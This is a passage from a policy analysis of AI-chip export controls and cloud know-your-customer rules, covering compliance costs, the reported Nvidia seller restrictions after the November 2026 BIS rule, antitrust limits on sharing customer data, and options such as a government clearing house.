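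Such estimates matter more for smaller companies, especially if the estimates leave out part of the work. A cloud provider needs trained staff, screening software and legal advice before it can check its first customer, and these cost much the same whether it has 50 customers or 500. In the table, which uses invented figures, each basic check costs $300, and the large provider's programme costs more because it operates in more countries.

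| | Small general cloud | Large general cloud | Neocloud with a few big customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers | 200 | 50,000 | 10 |
| Annual revenue | $10 million | $2.5 billion | $1 billion |
| Fixed cost of the programme | $600,000 | $6 million | $600,000 |
| Cost of the checks | $60,000 | $15 million | $3,000 |
| Total cost per customer | $3,300 | $420 | $60,300 |
| Total cost as a share of revenue | 6.6% | 0.84% | 0.06% |

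The small general cloud pays almost eight times as much per customer as the large one, and it can't easily pass the cost on to customers when the large one charges less. The neocloud pays the most per customer, but even if a thorough check of each of its ten customers cost $50,000, the whole programme would take only 0.11% of its revenue.

The burden therefore depends on the rule's threshold. A duty to check only customers with thousands of AI chips would fall mostly on companies that can afford it. The identity checks in the January 2024 proposal had no such threshold and would have hurt small general-purpose cloud providers most. The pattern is similar but milder among banks. GAO found that compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks it studied, but less than 1% at each of the three largest.

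Unclear rules add to the fixed costs of compliance. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer writes that the November 2026 rule doesn't clearly settle whether a data centre must add up the computing power it provides to separate restricted customers, and advises companies to document the method they use. A legal opinion on that question costs about the same for a centre with 1,000 chips as for one with 100,000.

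New chip designers have a similar problem. Suppose an application for approved status costs $100,000 in staff time and legal fees. A start-up with 420 working prototypes would pay about $238 per chip, while a designer that sells five million chips would pay two cents. The wait probably matters more than the money, because an approved competitor can place its order while the start-up waits for an answer. The best counterargument is that the start-up normally has to apply only once and that, at least until the end of 2026, designers in many allied countries can qualify as authorised without applying.

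### After the November 2026 rule

Nvidia had begun restricting its customers before BIS acted. *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* (Singh) summarises a CNBC report that Nvidia had said it would not sell to companies that rented more than half of their AI chips to Chinese firms. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) instead describes the limit as a requirement to earn at least 51% of revenue outside China.

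The two versions can give different results. Suppose a neocloud rents 450 chips to Chinese customers at $3 an hour and 550 to others at $2. Chinese customers rent 45% of the chips but bring in 55% of the revenue, so the neocloud would pass the test based on chips and fail the one based on revenue. The chip version is close to the 50% test that BIS interprets its 2023 controls as containing.

After BIS announced the rule, chip sellers reportedly became much stricter, telling neoclouds they would not supply chips if any capacity went to Chinese firms (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). The claim comes from two people who spoke to CNBC anonymously. Nvidia and BIS did not immediately respond to CNBC's questions (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity to Chinese*). Stan, Singh and the Hindustan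 Times all rely on CNBC, so they don't independently confirm the claim.

CNBC also reported, citing three unnamed people, that sellers were looking for other buyers. Two of the three said the sellers appeared to be offering chips meant for data centres that would have rented them to Chinese companies.

The reported ban is much stricter than the rule, which lets a data centre provide Chinese companies with the equivalent of about 758 H100s without a licence under the new control. The reports are thinly sourced but plausible, because a total ban is the safest policy for a seller. At about $31,000 each, 5,000 H100s cost $155 million, and the maximum penalty for selling them illegally is twice that, or $310 million. The seller earns nothing extra if the data centre later rents 500 of those chips to a company in Beijing. Banks similarly close the accounts of lawful customers who seem too risky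 to keep.

If sellers keep to this policy, neoclouds that served Chinese customers will have to choose between those customers and new chips. The largest clouds may be better able to negotiate, because sellers would lose more by refusing them. Neocloud shares have also fallen, but Singh links this to doubts about whether the AI boom will last, so it is weak evidence of the rule's effects.

The Tech Portal cites a Reuters report of 12 November that Chinese AI firms were trying to secure capacity at overseas data centres before the rule arrived. Early contracts may not help them much, because the rule has no general exemption for existing customers.

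### Where the customers can go

The November rule covers advanced US chips in foreign data centres anywhere, so a Chinese customer that leaves a cloud in Japan for one in Norway will face the same limit. Its main alternatives are clouds in China and chips from Chinese designers such as Huawei. Clouds in China can't replace foreign capacity quickly, because Chinese companies own only a small share of the world's AI computing power. But losing access abroad gives Chinese companies a strong reason to buy Huawei's chips, and those sales would help Huawei improve them.

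Nvidia lobbied against the rule and argued that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States, according to a Gizmodo report that The Tech Portal cites. Nvidia isn't neutral, since it would lose sales, but the risk it describes is real. The company has also warned customers that the Remote Access Security Act, if it passes, could expose cloud providers and their customers to legal action.

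The Semiconductor Industry Association made a broader version of this argument in March 2025. It said that several years of export controls had led many customers around the world to turn to non-US chip suppliers. It also warned that if a US company's foreign subsidiary couldn't get approval to package chips, foreign packaging companies would take the business. About 70% of the US industry's revenue comes from overseas customers, so the concern is serious. However, the association was describing export controls in general, and a ban on sales drives customers away much more directly than a requirement to report them.

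A general reporting rule for US clouds would be easier to avoid than the November rule. A Brazilian developer that didn't want the US government to know its training dates could rent similar chips from a European cloud. How many customers would do so depends on prices, spare capacity and how much they mind being reported. In 2024, US cloud companies predicted losses, but their prediction remains untested.

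Reporting can also give a provider an advantage. In Malaysia and the other four newly restricted countries, US-owned data centres that file monthly reports do not need a destination licence, while locally owned competitors have to apply for one and wait. Customers who need chips quickly may therefore choose a US-owned provider.

### Why rivals can't simply compare customers

Cloud providers that serve the same customer could exchange figures to find its total use of computing power, but US antitrust law makes this risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), the Supreme Court held that box makers had violated the Act by telling one another the prices they charged particular customers, even though they had not agreed to fix prices.

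The Court later explained that such exchanges are not automatically illegal. Judges look at the type of information and the structure of the market. Old industry-wide totals are fairly safe, but current figures for named customers are much riskier, particularly when there are few sellers. Cloud providers would need to exchange these current figures. If Amazon and Google told each other how many chips Anthropic rented from them, each would know how easily Anthropic could leave if it raised prices.

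If several cloud providers shared a blacklist and agreed to refuse the same customer, the customer could accuse them of an illegal boycott. Congress can make exceptions, as it did for banks that share information about suspected money laundering. A 2015 cybersecurity law also included an antitrust exemption for companies that exchanged information about threats.

A government-run clearing house would avoid most of the problem. Each cloud provider would file separately, as the law required, and would never see another provider's figures. If provider A reported that a developer had used 6 × 10^24 FLOP and provider B reported 5 × 10^24, the clearing house would add the two and find that the developer had passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which neither provider could have known from its own figures.

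The clearing house should give the result only to officials. If it told cloud A that the customer had passed the threshold, A could work out that the customer had bought at least 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or at least 40% of its total, elsewhere, which would be very useful to A's sales team.

An independent clearing house could do the same job and might reassure companies that don't want the government to hold all the raw data. One model is the US requirement, introduced after the 2008 financial crisis, that traders report certain derivatives contracts to registered data repositories, which regulators can consult. But a private intermediary could still be unlawful. In 2023, the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, a company that collected data from competing meat processors and sold them detailed reports, alleging that this had helped the processors restrict competition. A clearing house for cloud records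 would be much safer if it sent nothing back to the cloud providers and worked under a law that defined who could see which data.

### Comparing the remedies

Internal information barriers are the cheapest way to deal with conflicts of interest. A cloud provider would keep customers' answers in a compliance department, log who opened each file, and bar staff who build or sell its own models from seeing them. Foundries could keep the same information from their chip-design teams. However, information can still get past these barriers through other contacts. FTC staff found that one person had sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years. One of the companies described employees working inside a partner's teams as "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge.

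Direct filing solves more of the problem because the competitor never receives the answers. An approved chip designer already gives BIS information about its owners and planned products, and the foundry only has to find its name on the approved list. BIS could use the same arrangement for data centres. The Osaka operator would send its customer list to BIS, and the server maker would learn only whether it could ship. BIS would have far more work to do, and a supplier that knew less would be less likely to notice a lie. The Stored Communications Act would again be an obstacle for US-owned clouds.

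Exemptions by size reduce the burden on small companies, and they should depend on the size of the customer rather than the provider. A neocloud with 2,000 H100s is tiny by industry standards, yet one customer using all of its chips at 40% utilisation could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 146 days. If small customers were exempt, the neocloud would still have to check that customer, while a general cloud with 200 ordinary business customers might have nobody to check.

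Of these remedies, only common rules among allies would deal with customers who move abroad. If Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the EU required the same reports, a developer would gain little by changing providers. The Semiconductor Industry Association has asked for such coordination so that US companies can compete on equal terms. Agreement would take years, and each government would have to decide which of its companies' secrets to share with Washington. In the November rule, BIS relies on pressure instead. Besides import restrictions, it mentions stricter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion and blacklisting for foreign companies that take part in it. That may discourage evasion, but it gives allied governments little reason to set up their own reporting systems.
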